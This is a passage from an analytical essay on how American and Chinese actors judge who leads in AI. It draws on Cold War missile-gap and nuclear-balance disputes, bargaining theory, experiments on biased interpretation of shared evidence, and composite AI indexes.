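- Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, called for a congressional investigation and pointed to a forecast that American cloud companies would spend about $1 trillion in 2027, eight times as much as China.

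Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, accepted CAISI's report and agreed that China was closing the gap, but denied that regulation was the reason. The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026), an opinion article on proposals to restrict open models, claims in its headline that China has overtaken America, but in its text only that China is closing the gap quickly.

The blogger thezvi, who put K3 about six months behind, called the Axios headline wrong and complained that it relied on Arena alone. He thinks many people want a story in which China has caught up, some because they favour open models and others because they oppose regulation. His own estimate also suits him, since he opposes selling China more computing power.

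These reactions suggest that people may be more biased toward their own advice than toward their country. A deregulator looks wise if regulation is causing America to lose its lead, and a critic of AI spending looks wise if a cheaper Chinese model is nearly as good. Someone with this bias would choose the measure that best supports his past recommendations, even if it made his country look weak. The experiments on self-rating asked people about their own driving or leadership, so it was obvious whom they would want to flatter. It is less obvious with an adviser, who has a country, a party and a reputation, because a measure that makes one of them look good may make another look bad.

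### How much a public claim reveals

A claim that suits the speaker reveals little about what he believes. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a chip executive privately believes China is close. The executive would say so 90% of the time if he believed it and 80% of the time if he didn't, because saying it helps him either way. After hearing the claim, the listener should raise his estimate only from 50% to 53%.

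A claim that hurts the speaker reveals more about what the speaker believes. Moonshot admitted to trailing two rivals when, according to a Bloomberg report cited by NDTV, it was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. Suppose a company in that position would make this admission 30% of the time if it believed it trailed, but only 3% of the time if it believed it led. The admission should then raise a listener's estimate that Moonshot believes it trails from 50% to 91%.

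This overstates the case a little, because Moonshot knew that outsiders would test K3 within hours. A false claim to first place would have damaged its credibility, so modesty may have been the better sales strategy. Moonshot also left cyber tests and most mathematics out of its launch results, and a company can be candid about its rank while choosing which tests count towards it.

Claims that sound modest can also be self-interested. After the Beijing conference, Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported an analyst's suggestion that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200s. The moderator had ended the panel by calling for more money and computing power for Chinese AI.

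Tang's warning was also reasonable given the evidence. In early January 2026, China's lag on Epoch's index was close to nine months, above its average of seven, and had been growing since the previous April. Tang was informed and the warning was roughly accurate, so no hidden motive is needed to explain it.

### What people stake on their position

Forecasts of a defined event are better evidence of an actor's confidence than descriptions of the present. The Beijing panel had to estimate the chance that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who used to work at OpenAI, called the probability "quite high" and gave no number. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20% and added that this was "already very optimistic".

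Lin's answer allows a rough test for mutual optimism, since an American's estimate of the chance that an American company will lead conflicts with Lin's if the two add up to more than 100%. An estimate of 75% would not conflict with Lin's, but 90% would. If Yao had 60% in mind, any American estimate above 40% would conflict with that. Sacks said he believed America would win, but he attached a condition and gave no number.

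Lin and Yao spoke to the same audience and both work for large Chinese technology companies, so strategy doesn't easily explain their disagreement. Yao expected China to keep copying discoveries quickly and improving on them, as it had in manufacturing and electric cars, and he counted electricity as a strength. Lin emphasised computing power, where he thought the United States might be ahead by a factor of ten to a hundred, and said that serving customers used up most of what Chinese laboratories had. Lin also called the question "dangerous", because a speaker at such an event isn't supposed to be discouraging about everything, and that pressure makes his low estimate more credible.

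A good survey would ask researchers in both countries this question anonymously and define "most advanced" beforehand. A poll of the general public would be less useful, because most people know only what politicians and journalists tell them about AI models.

Six months later, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers less than two days after launching K3 because demand had nearly exhausted its computing capacity, which supported Lin's account of the shortage. China's government wants technological self-reliance, but in January it was reportedly ready to approve imports of H200s, on which the United States had imposed a 25% tariff. It would have little reason to do so if it thought Chinese chips were good enough and plentiful.

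American spending is harder to interpret, since a company might spend hundreds of billions of dollars because it is sure of winning or because it is afraid of losing.

Investors also back their beliefs with money. thezvi reports that on the day of K3's release, Google's shares fell by 4.4%, SpaceX's by 3.1% and Nvidia's by more than 2%. But share prices reflect expected profits, and investors could think that American models are still the best while expecting cheap Chinese ones to force prices down. Nvidia's fall doesn't fit Baker's argument that K3 was good for chipmakers, although a single day's trading isn't enough to refute it.

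Internal forecasts and board papers would be the best evidence, if the people writing them had no reason to impress anyone. DeepSeek's internal agent test is a small example, but the company chose to publish it.

### Telling optimism, strategy and honest disagreement apart

An actor that makes a flattering claim may sincerely overrate itself, may be making the claim for strategic reasons, or may honestly think that a different measure matters most. Observers could better distinguish these explanations if they knew whether the actor makes the same claim in private and how it responds when its preferred measure no longer favours it.

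| Explanation | In private | When the favourite measure turns unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere optimism | Makes the same claim | Finds another measure and believes in it |
| Strategic talk | May claim something else | Uses whichever measure helps the argument |
| Honest difference | Makes the same claim | Keeps the measure and admits to losing ground |

The Chinese think tank CAICT passes the second test, since it kept its method of counting AI servers when the figures turned against China.

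Sacks's record looks more like strategic talk, since he kept giving the same advice even as his estimates of the lead and the dangers he cited changed. Evidence that he privately thought the lead was comfortable would strengthen that reading, and it would be weaker if he had ever said a lead was large enough to leave room for regulation.

These statements give the least support to sincere optimism, partly because it is the hardest to observe. If a laboratory turned down a joint safety agreement because its own forecasts showed it winning, that would be good evidence. People who are modest in public may still be optimistic in private. Trump and Tang agreed about who was ahead in January 2026, but they may have had very different expectations about who would be ahead in 2030.

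### From talking point to belief

Strategic claims can become sincere beliefs once other people repeat them, because listeners usually hear a number without learning why the speaker chose it.

DeepSeek's "3 to 6 months" applied to one model's performance on reasoning benchmarks. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind" in their technical and intelligence capabilities, without limiting the claim to reasoning. The press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats attributed the range to "some experts" and connected it with models like Kimi K3. Khanna may not have taken the figure from DeepSeek, since Sacks had used the same range a year earlier.

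Lin's 20% changed in a similar way. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported it as "less than 20% by their estimates", attributing it to the whole panel, though Yao had called the chance quite high. A headline on 17 July claimed that K3 had erased the American lead, and a day later Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) stated as background that K3 had "all but erased" it. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story from September, took K3's fall on the Artificial Analysis Index as a sign that "China's AI lead is fluid", though K3 had never led that index.

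Repetition is persuasive because people mistake copies for independent confirmation. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that China has caught up, and one report should double the odds, raising the probability to 67%. If she reads three articles based on the same post and treats them as independent, she doubles the odds three times and reaches 89%. Thezvi thinks this kind of reasoning has persuaded much of Washington more than once and affected policy. That is a commentator's judgement, but the figures in Khanna's letter show how easily a loose estimate can get into official correspondence.

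In the United States, this process mostly spreads pessimism, the belief that the rival is close. The same statements could encourage optimism in China. China Daily took its 3% figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, and a Chinese official may well trust a foreign analyst's praise more than a domestic boast. An American who exaggerates China's progress to win an argument about regulation could make Chinese officials more confident, even if he never believed the claim himself.

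## Earlier disputes over relative strength: the missile gap and the nuclear balance

American and Chinese officials' private views of their positions in AI may stay secret for decades. But the United States has declassified many of its estimates of Soviet strength, which show what officials told each other about who was ahead.

### Why rivals disagree about strength

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey studied all international wars since 1700 and concluded that war starts when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Jane Takes On History's *Why Do We Have Wars?* (2022) calls this his most important claim. Kirkus Reviews (1973) quotes Blainey as calling war "a dispute about measurements". On this view, fighting shows which side is stronger, and peace returns once both sides roughly agree on the answer. Blainey also thought peace was more likely when one side was clearly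 stronger than when the two were evenly matched, presumably because an even balance is easier to misjudge.

Geoffrey Blainey blamed irrational moods for mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to win a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked whether rational leaders could make the same mistake. In his example, two states must divide $100, and fighting would cost each of them $20. A state that is certain of winning expects to gain $80 from war and won't settle for less. If both are certain, they demand $160 in total, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both.

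The example also shows how much optimism it takes to rule out a bargain. If one state puts its chance of winning at p and the other at r, some division satisfies both as long as

(100p − 20) + (100r − 20) ≤ 100, which means p + r ≤ 1.4

Two rivals who put their chances of winning at 70% and 60% are together too optimistic, because their chances can't add up to more than 100%, but they demand only $50 and $40, so they can still settle. If they put their chances at 80% and 70%, they demand $60 and $50 and can't settle.

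Since war would waste $40, both states could gain by comparing what they know and correcting their estimates. Fearon argues that they don't because each has private information about its weapons, plans and willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Because a state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to keep its rival from preparing, neither can simply take the other's word.

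Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, perhaps partly because the Japanese army concealed what it could do. Japan's British allies judged it more accurately. Few senior Japanese leaders were highly confident of victory, as Fearon notes, so overconfidence on one side was apparently enough to bring about the war. Fearon also shows that two states can agree completely on their relative strength and still fight if one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer.

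His theory fits disagreements about numbers better than disagreements about which numbers matter. He grants that analysts with the same facts could differ over how a new technology would affect a battle, but he attributes this to the limits of human reasoning, because he holds that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. The missile gap was mainly a disagreement about a number, while the long argument over the two superpowers' arsenals in the 1970s was about which number mattered.

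### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. It launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In February 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The defense secretary, Neil McElroy, told the Senate that year that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

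The American agencies disagreed about how many launchers the Soviet Union would have. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, compares the secret estimates with the true figures, which analysts worked out later. The table combines its numbers with those in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and in the original estimates.

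| Soviet ICBM launchers in | Date of estimate | Army and Navy | CIA or majority view | Air Force | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | February 1960 | 140 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | August 1960 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | June 1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | at least 120 | 4 |
| Mid-1963 | February 1960 | 350 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
| Mid-1963 | August 1960 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
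| Mid-1963 | June 1961 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |
| Mid-1963 | September 1961 | 75–125 | 75–125 | 250 | 91 |

In August 1960, the Air Force expected four times as many Soviet launchers by mid-1961 as the Army and Navy did. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, write that each service believed the projections would affect its share of the defence budget, and that the worst exaggerations came from the service likely to benefit from them. The Army and Navy also had a reason to estimate low, since they competed with the Air Force for money. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August estimate and say that these footnotes supported the services' short-term interests.

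The footnotes in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, many of which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, also contain arguments. The agencies could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the Soviet test ranges. The Army's intelligence chief thought this was evidence that there were few missiles. His Air Force counterpart reasoned from Soviet doctrine and history that Soviet leaders would settle for nothing less than military superiority, and the Air Force believed that American spies and aircraft were missing the launchers. Spy planes had left large areas of the Soviet Union unphotographed, so the evidence could not rule out either view.

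Rivalry between the services explains only part of the error. The Air Force's August estimate for mid-1961 was four times the Army and Navy's, but even the lower estimate was more than twelve times too high. Every agency had assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy large numbers of the SS-6, the missile it kept testing. The SS-6 was reliable but cumbersome, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

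### What the satellites found

In August 1960, an American reconnaissance satellite returned its first film of the Soviet Union. According to Bird and Bird, that mission produced more usable photographs of the country than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. In December, a satellite photographed an ICBM site for the first time, and sharper pictures from the following summer showed two launch complexes. Test launches also showed that the Soviet Union was developing smaller missiles, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, said that the missile gap was a hoax.

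One good photograph can show that a launch site exists, but showing that there are no others requires coverage of most of the places where they could be. By September 1961, the analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the likely areas. They expected future complexes to have eight launchers each, so a force of 200 launchers would have needed about 25 complexes. If these had been spread evenly, the analysts should have found at least a dozen, but they had five confirmed or possible ones.

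The estimate of 21 September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. That was still too high, but its forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 turned out to be right. The photographs had lowered all the estimates, but the Air Force dissented again. It now thought the Soviet Union had had about 50 launchers in mid-1961, a quarter of what it had predicted a year earlier but at least twice what everyone else believed.

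More photographs narrowed the range further. In August 1960, the agencies' forecasts for mid-1963 had ranged from 200 to 700 launchers. A later estimate published by the Office of the Historian put the number in operation on 1 October 1963 at 105 to 120.

Bird and Bird conclude that the United States was ahead by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, yet it believed it was falling behind. Penkovsky's account implies that Khrushchev knew his own force was tiny, so neither government seems to have overrated itself in ICBMs, which is the reverse of mutual optimism. The case fits Fearon's account of misrepresentation well, since Khrushchev could hope to win concessions over Berlin by claiming missiles he didn't have. It also resembles the argument over Kimi K3, where alarm about America's position supported the advice some Americans were giving.

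Even in 1961, which missile count mattered depended a little on where people lived. The September estimate could reassure Americans but not West Germans, because it gave the Soviet Union 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

### The nuclear balance of the 1970s

A decade later, the two superpowers were negotiating over numbers they both accepted. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) led in 1972 to an interim agreement that capped launchers, including those still under construction. The ceilings for ICBMs were 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, according to NATO (1973), and the baseline ceilings for submarine missiles were 656 and 740. In total, the Soviet Union could have 38% more launchers than the United States.

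But one launcher might hold a missile with a single warhead, and another a missile with several that could hit separate targets. The agreement put almost no limits on the quality of the missiles and none on bombers. P. J. Friel, writing before the two sides completed the second treaty, SALT II, gave figures for both arsenals as of the same date.

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Leader |
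|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | over 2,000 | over 2,500 | Soviet Union |
| Warheads they could deliver | over 10,000 | over 5,000 | United States |
| Throw-weight of a main land-based missile | about 2,000 lb | 7,000 lb, or 15,000–20,000 lb | Soviet Union |

Throw-weight is the payload a missile can carry, so a missile with more of it can carry bigger warheads or more of them. The American figure follows from Friel's statement that the main Soviet missiles had 3.5 to 10 times the throw-weight of Minuteman, the standard American ICBM.

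Analysts also compared explosive power, and that comparison had rival units of its own. Megatonnage adds up the yields of all the warheads. But a blast spreads upwards as well as outwards, so a bomb eight times as powerful destroys only about four times the area. Analysts therefore also calculated

equivalent megatonnage = the sum over all warheads of (yield in megatons)^(2/3)

In a hypothetical case, side A has 100 missiles, each with eight warheads of an eighth of a megaton apiece. Side B has 150 missiles, each with a single one-megaton warhead.

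| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 100 | 150 |
| Warheads | 800 | 150 |
| Megatonnage | 100 | 150 |
| Equivalent megatonnage | 200 | 150 |

In this example, B leads on missiles and megatonnage, and A leads on warheads and equivalent megatonnage, even though everyone knows exactly what both sides own. Unlike B, the real Soviet Union also led on equivalent megatonnage, along with delivery vehicles, throw-weight and the area of unprotected targets it could destroy, according to an analysis held by the National Security Archive. According to the same analysis, simple measures had described the balance better when one side had a clear margin in every category.

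Accuracy further complicated the argument. To destroy a missile in a hardened silo, a warhead must land close to it, and by the usual formula, halving the typical miss distance helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. A lead in throw-weight therefore mattered much more against silos if the missiles were also accurate. The Heritage Foundation's *NATO and the Strategic Nuclear Balance* argued that Soviet missiles now had both advantages, which would leave America's land-based missiles extremely vulnerable in the early or middle 1980s.

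But the United States also had bombers and submarine-launched missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) points out that the country kept its lead in total warheads and in how well its forces could survive an attack. Those who saw a Soviet advantage looked instead at "residual" throw-weight, the payload of the launchers that would remain after an exchange of strikes.

Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reports a remark by the Harvard professor Paul Doty that American hawks argued from throw-weight and doves from warheads. The hawks, who wanted more weapons, picked the measure on which their own country trailed. If national pride had guided them, they would have picked warheads. Doty's remark doesn't show that either group was insincere, since someone who believed that throw-weight decided wars would have had good reason to become a hawk.

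### Marshall on estimating military power

Andrew Marshall, a RAND Corporation analyst who later spent four decades running the Pentagon's office for comparing military strength, had explained the underlying problem before SALT began. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), he complained that most comparisons just listed troops, ships and missiles. He called this an evasion, because a list doesn't show how one country's forces would do against another's. He gave the example of 1940, when Germany defeated British and French forces that were about equal to its own.

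He argued that a country's strength in a war depends on where the war takes place, how it starts and who can supply their troops. One method he liked was to draw lines on a map of Asia showing how far the United States and China could each support a given number of units. Contrary to what many people assumed, the two countries' lines met well inside the continent, even near India's northern border. A count of soldiers would not have shown this, because it leaves out roads, ports and aircraft.

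Marshall even doubted that countries could be ranked by military power. If A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, C might still be able to beat A. No single score can represent such a cycle. An Arena rating or an ECI score would have the same limitation if AI systems ever competed directly and their results formed a cycle.

He thought the best available method was to work out the results of a range of possible wars and then weight each by its likelihood and importance. But he admitted that these weights would be subjective. Two analysts could agree about how every war would end and still disagree about who was stronger, because one expected a nuclear exchange and the other a land war in Germany.

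Photographs and treaties had given both governments a rough count of each other's launchers. But the count could not show whether launchers mattered more than warheads, because that depended on what kind of war would be fought. In the mid-1980s, Air Force Magazine still reported substantial disagreement about the consequences of America's relative decline and said that comparing numbers of forces and weapons could not settle the question.

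Some of the argument in the 1970s was about facts, though. Americans could count Soviet silos but had to estimate the yield and accuracy of the warheads inside. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* says that comparisons of military effectiveness are very sensitive to such details, while slightly different figures would not materially change estimates of harm to civilians. Better data would therefore have helped planners worried about silos much more than those worried about cities.

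Disagreement over what counts can also make a bargain easier. At a 1958 conference on surprise attack, Western governments wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, while the Soviet Union wanted to monitor ground forces in Central Europe. Each side tried to persuade the other to adopt its priorities. Marshall pointed out that the West could have offered to let the Soviets monitor its ground forces in exchange for monitoring Soviet missiles. Each side would have received the information it considered most important. It is doubtful that the Soviet Union would have accepted, because inspectors would have discovered how few ICBMs it had.

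Marshall also warned against treating official statements as personal opinions. When a Soviet tank marshal argued for conventional forces, he was probably speaking as the chief representative of the tank forces. The same caution applies to the U.S. Air Force's estimates and to a chip executive's statements about Chinese AI.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nearest equivalent of a missile launcher in AI is a large data centre, which satellites can photograph. But a photograph doesn't show how capable the models inside are, so evaluators have to test them. The number of launchers at Plesetsk, one of the first Soviet ICBM sites, didn't depend on who photographed the site, whereas a model's test score depends on the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores showed. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

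Missile forces also changed slowly enough for a count to stay useful. In the September 1961 estimate, 18 months was considered fast for the Soviet Union to bring a launch site into operation, so analysts who found a new site usually had more than a year's warning. A new AI model can lose its place in the rankings within about two months, as Kimi K3 did. By the time two governments agreed on a test and ran it, the models they tested might no longer be the best.

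The Cold War evidence is also one-sided, because most of it comes from American files. It shows which measures American officials and analysts preferred, but reveals much less about what Soviet leaders privately believed in the 1970s. Both governments might have thought they were losing, or one might have been confident while the other was afraid. Neither dispute ended in a war between the superpowers, so these cases don't test Blainey's claim about how wars begin.

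Rivals who agreed completely about their relative strength could still fail to reach a bargain. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that a state may not trust its rival to keep a promise, especially if the rival is about to become stronger. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* argues that this distrust would be the more serious danger before one state builds a superintelligence. If so, proposals for shared measures of AI address the less serious problem.

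## Whether shared measures of AI would bring beliefs together

Suppose that Washington and Beijing tested each other's best models together and published the results. Before the test, an American official thinks the United States is twelve months ahead, and a Chinese official thinks the United States is three months ahead. The results show a six-month American lead. If both officials give the test as much weight as their earlier opinions, the American's estimate falls to nine months and the Chinese official's rises to four and a half, which halves their disagreement. They could still disagree completely about who will win, because one may think a six-month lead is decisive while the other thinks it hardly matters.

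### Four sources of disagreement

People who disagree about who is ahead may have different data, use different measures, weigh the same measures differently, or hold different theories of what decides the contest.

| Source | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Figures from 2022 put China ahead on AI servers, and figures from 2023 put the US ahead | Newer or better-checked numbers |
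| Measures | DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by two months on its maker's tests and by eight on CAISI's | An agreed set of tests |
| Weights | A university could rank V4 Pro above Claude Opus 4.6, and a security agency below it | An agreed purpose |
| Theories | Some people expect the first very powerful system to decide the contest, others the spread of AI through the economy | Evidence about outcomes |

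A shared measure is one whose definition and results the rivals accept, so it deals with the first two sources almost by definition. It settles the weights only if the rivals want the same thing from AI. It can't settle the theories about whether a model's abilities bring wealth or power, because a test measures only what the model can do today.

Economists have a partial answer to this last difficulty, which is to find short-term measures that predict long-term outcomes. Susan Athey recommended this at a Stanford workshop summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020). For example, someone who wants to know whether a school programme raises earnings can't wait ten years, but may know from earlier programmes that test scores predict earnings. AI has no earlier contests to learn from, so nobody can say whether compute in one year predicts productivity or military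 strength ten years later.

### The case for a common yardstick

Laboratory evidence gives some reason for hope, since people in Dunning's experiments rated themselves lower when someone else set the criteria. In Behavioral Scientist, Don Moore gives an example from his own teaching. His students used to complain that they all deserved A's, but the complaints almost stopped after he started sharing copies of excellent work and explaining how he had calculated the grades. However, the students had to accept his grades even if they disagreed, and no evaluator has that authority over two governments.

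Choosing tests in advance has a more certain benefit. If two equally good models take ten tests, and each has an even chance of winning each test, a company that can pick any three results to publish will have at least three wins to choose from 95% of the time. If it has to name the three tests beforehand, it will win all three only 12.5% of the time.

Both companies can report only the tests their own model wins. In 89% of cases, each model wins at least three of the ten tests, so each company can accurately report three wins over the other. A list of tests fixed in advance would prevent this even if neither company became less biased.

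### Negotiators who read the same file

Both sides in a lawsuit care about the same number, the sum the judge will award, and can read the same documents. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 MBA students a 27-page file about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The students worked in pairs, one suing the other for $100,000. They had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they failed to settle, the plaintiff got what a judge had awarded after reading the same file. The judge's figure, which the students didn't know, was $30,560.

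Before negotiating, each student guessed the award and could earn money or course credit for being close. In the 26 pairs that received no further help, plaintiffs guessed an average of $21,783 more than defendants, or about 70% of the true award. Of these pairs, 35% failed to settle.

This is strong evidence that shared measures alone may not bring beliefs together. The students had identical data, a single agreed measure and a reward for accuracy, yet each side interpreted the file in its own favour. Two governments with the same test report could show the same bias when they forecast the next test's results.

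The other 23 pairs received a short warning that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and space to list them. The average gap between their guesses fell to $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle. Telling disputants about the bias had not helped by itself. In earlier experiments by Babcock and colleagues, disputants who were told about it expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. A briefing on optimistic bias could therefore leave American officials more convinced that the Chinese are biased, and vice versa.

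Whether people reach agreement also depends on when they learn which side they are on. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review an experiment in which some pairs of participants learned their sides only after reading the case file. Of those pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who knew from the start. People apparently interpret facts differently when they already know what they want the facts to show. Governments always know which side they are on, but they could at least agree on tests for models that neither country has trained yet, when neither can be sure which tests will favor it.

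The same review covers a study of teacher pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, which look more like the argument over AI. School boards and teachers' unions often compare local salaries with those in similar districts, but the two sides named different districts as similar. The districts the unions listed had higher average salaries. Neither side had to dispute the salary figures, because each could choose its comparisons.

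A government could copy the remedy that worked by having its analysts write the strongest case that their country is behind. It is uncertain whether this would help, because the experiment was small, used students, and may have hinted at the result the researchers hoped for by asking participants to list weaknesses. The students were also estimating a number that had a correct answer. An official who lists his country's weaknesses may better estimate how far it lags on some test, but he still has to decide how much that test matters.

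### When mixed evidence drives people apart

A 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper suggests that shared evidence can push beliefs further apart. They recruited 48 Stanford students, half supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. All of them read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they don't. Each group thought the study that supported its view was better. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters reported that the evidence had moved them 1.5 points further towards the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further away.

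Joint tests of AI would almost certainly produce mixed results, so they would do harm if such results pushed people's views further apart. But the experiment had two weaknesses. It asked students to report how far their views had moved, which they may not have known, and it had no comparison group that read nothing or read only one of the studies.

Later studies have mostly failed to find that evidence backfires. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found polarisation over capital punishment in people's own reports of how their views had changed. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) called polarisation real but infrequent. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large experiments that randomly assigned people to receive different information. One of them, on gun control,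 surveyed about 2,100 Americans soon after a mass shooting. On average, people in the experiments moved towards the evidence if they moved at all, whatever they had thought before.

One of the three experiments included the 1979 design, and it shows how the original result came about. Among 118 people who read mixed evidence on the death penalty, supporters again said that they had become more supportive, by 2.6 points, and opponents said that they had become more opposed, by 3.1. When Guess and Coppock compared the randomly assigned groups with one another, the apparent backlash disappeared. (*Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects some participant counts and other slips in the published article, but none of the corrections changes its conclusions.)

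In *Confronting Core Issues*, researchers used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's most deeply held positions, and found polarisation only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. A sober table of results is therefore unlikely to polarise readers, though the accompanying press releases might if they are hostile.

Even if evidence doesn't backfire, it may not bring people's beliefs closer together. The book *Persuasion in Parallel* reports an experiment by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby in which some participants read an article arguing for a flat income tax. Among 518 policy professionals, Republicans moved 0.52 points towards the tax on a seven-point scale and Democrats moved 0.29 points. The parties had started about 2.5 points apart, so the article left them at least as far apart as before. Ten days later, less than half of the article's effect remained.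 Similarly, if a new test shows China doing better than expected, American and Chinese officials may both raise their estimates of China and still disagree as much as before.

### Reasonable people and the same test result

Evidence can also push unbiased people's beliefs further apart if they disagree about what it means. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) discusses an experiment in which Scott Plous gave people an article about a false alarm that had briefly put American nuclear forces on heightened alert. Officials caught the mistake within three minutes. Readers who had thought nuclear deterrence safe became more confident, while those who had thought it dangerous became more worried.

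Both reactions make sense. The alarm system had failed and the safeguards had worked, so the lesson depends on which of the two matters more for safety. Earlier incidents of this kind will have reassured a person who relies on safeguards, and another one will too. Plous thought people chose their theory to protect their opinion. Benoît and Dubra reply that the opinion may have come from the theory, and that the experiment can't show which came first. Santos-Pinto and Sobel raised the same problem about skilled people who call their own skill important.

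A Chinese model that matches last year's best American model at a tenth of the price is a similar case. One analyst believes that only the frontier counts and puts America's chance of winning at 60%. She would expect a permanent follower to produce cheap imitations, so she doubles the odds of an American win, which raises her estimate to 75%. Another analyst believes that cheap, widely used models will decide the contest and puts America's chance at 40%. He halves the odds, which lowers his estimate to 25%. Both analysts accept the same fact, but the gap between their estimates grows from 20 points to 50.

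The theory predicts that this will happen most among experts who already know the same body of evidence, and least when the evidence is of a new kind. More benchmark scores would therefore do little to unite people who have drawn opposite conclusions from earlier scores for years. A joint study of how much AI raises output in similar American and Chinese factories might do better, because neither camp based its views on such evidence. The study would also provide evidence about the theories themselves.

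### Adding everything up

Since no single measure settles who is ahead, several organisations have built composite indexes, which weight many measures and add them into one score. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) presents Stanford's index, which covers 36 countries and groups 42 indicators into eight pillars: research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. A panel of experts helped set the default weights, but users can adjust the weight of any indicator or pillar and see how the ranking changes.

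With the default weights, the United States has ranked first every year since 2018. In 2023, the last year in the data, China ranked second and Britain third. Users can set the public opinion pillar to zero if they consider it irrelevant, or switch to figures per person, which moves small countries such as Singapore up the ranking.

This openness helps two people discover, for example, that they differ only over how much education should count, but it doesn't settle who is right. Even the default weights don't purely reflect importance. Fattorini and colleagues gave responsible AI a low weight because they had little data on it, and that data was mostly a count of conference papers.

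*Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) presents another index, with enough detail to check how much the results depend on its weights. The United States scores 68.1 points and China 59.4. The paper reports each dimension's score after multiplying it by its weight, so dividing by the weight puts all seven dimensions on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dimension | Weight | United States | China | American lead |
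|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 56.5 | 51.5 | 5.0 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 74.0 | 56.0 | 18.0 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 86.0 | 66.5 | 19.5 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 60.2 | 58.1 | 2.1 |
| AI for science | 10% | 71.5 | 69.1 | 2.4 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 89.0 | 53.0 | 36.0 |
| Social impact | 10% | 41.0 | 70.0 | −29.0 |

China leads only on social impact, which covers the use and acceptance of AI in daily life but also counts industrial robots. If the seven dimensions counted equally, the United States would still lead by 7.7 points. It would also lead by 5.7 points without the policy and governance dimension, where its large advantage partly reflects how many AI laws American states have passed.

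China comes out ahead only if social impact gets much more weight. If the other weights shrink in proportion, the two countries tie when social impact counts for 31%, about three times its present share. If policy and governance is left out, they tie at 26%.

The 31% figure would look like cheating to anyone who expects the most capable system to decide the contest. But a follower of Jeffrey Ding, who thinks adoption will decide it, could defend weights of 40% for social impact, 20% each for industry and talent, and 5% for each of the other four. China would then lead by 63 to 58. A defensible reweighting can therefore reverse the order, but only if it rests on a particular theory. An analyst who claims a Chinese lead on these figures has to state that theory openly, so critics know to argue about the theory.

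The result also depends on how Li and Yin convert raw figures into scores, which they do by fixing a low and a high anchor for each indicator. Suppose one country has 80 units of something and its rival has 40. With anchors at 0 and 100, the gap is 40 points. With anchors at 0 and 200, it is 20, which has the same effect on the gap between the totals as halving the indicator's weight. Someone who wanted to favour one side could therefore move the anchors without changing the published weights.

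### What both sides would have to accept

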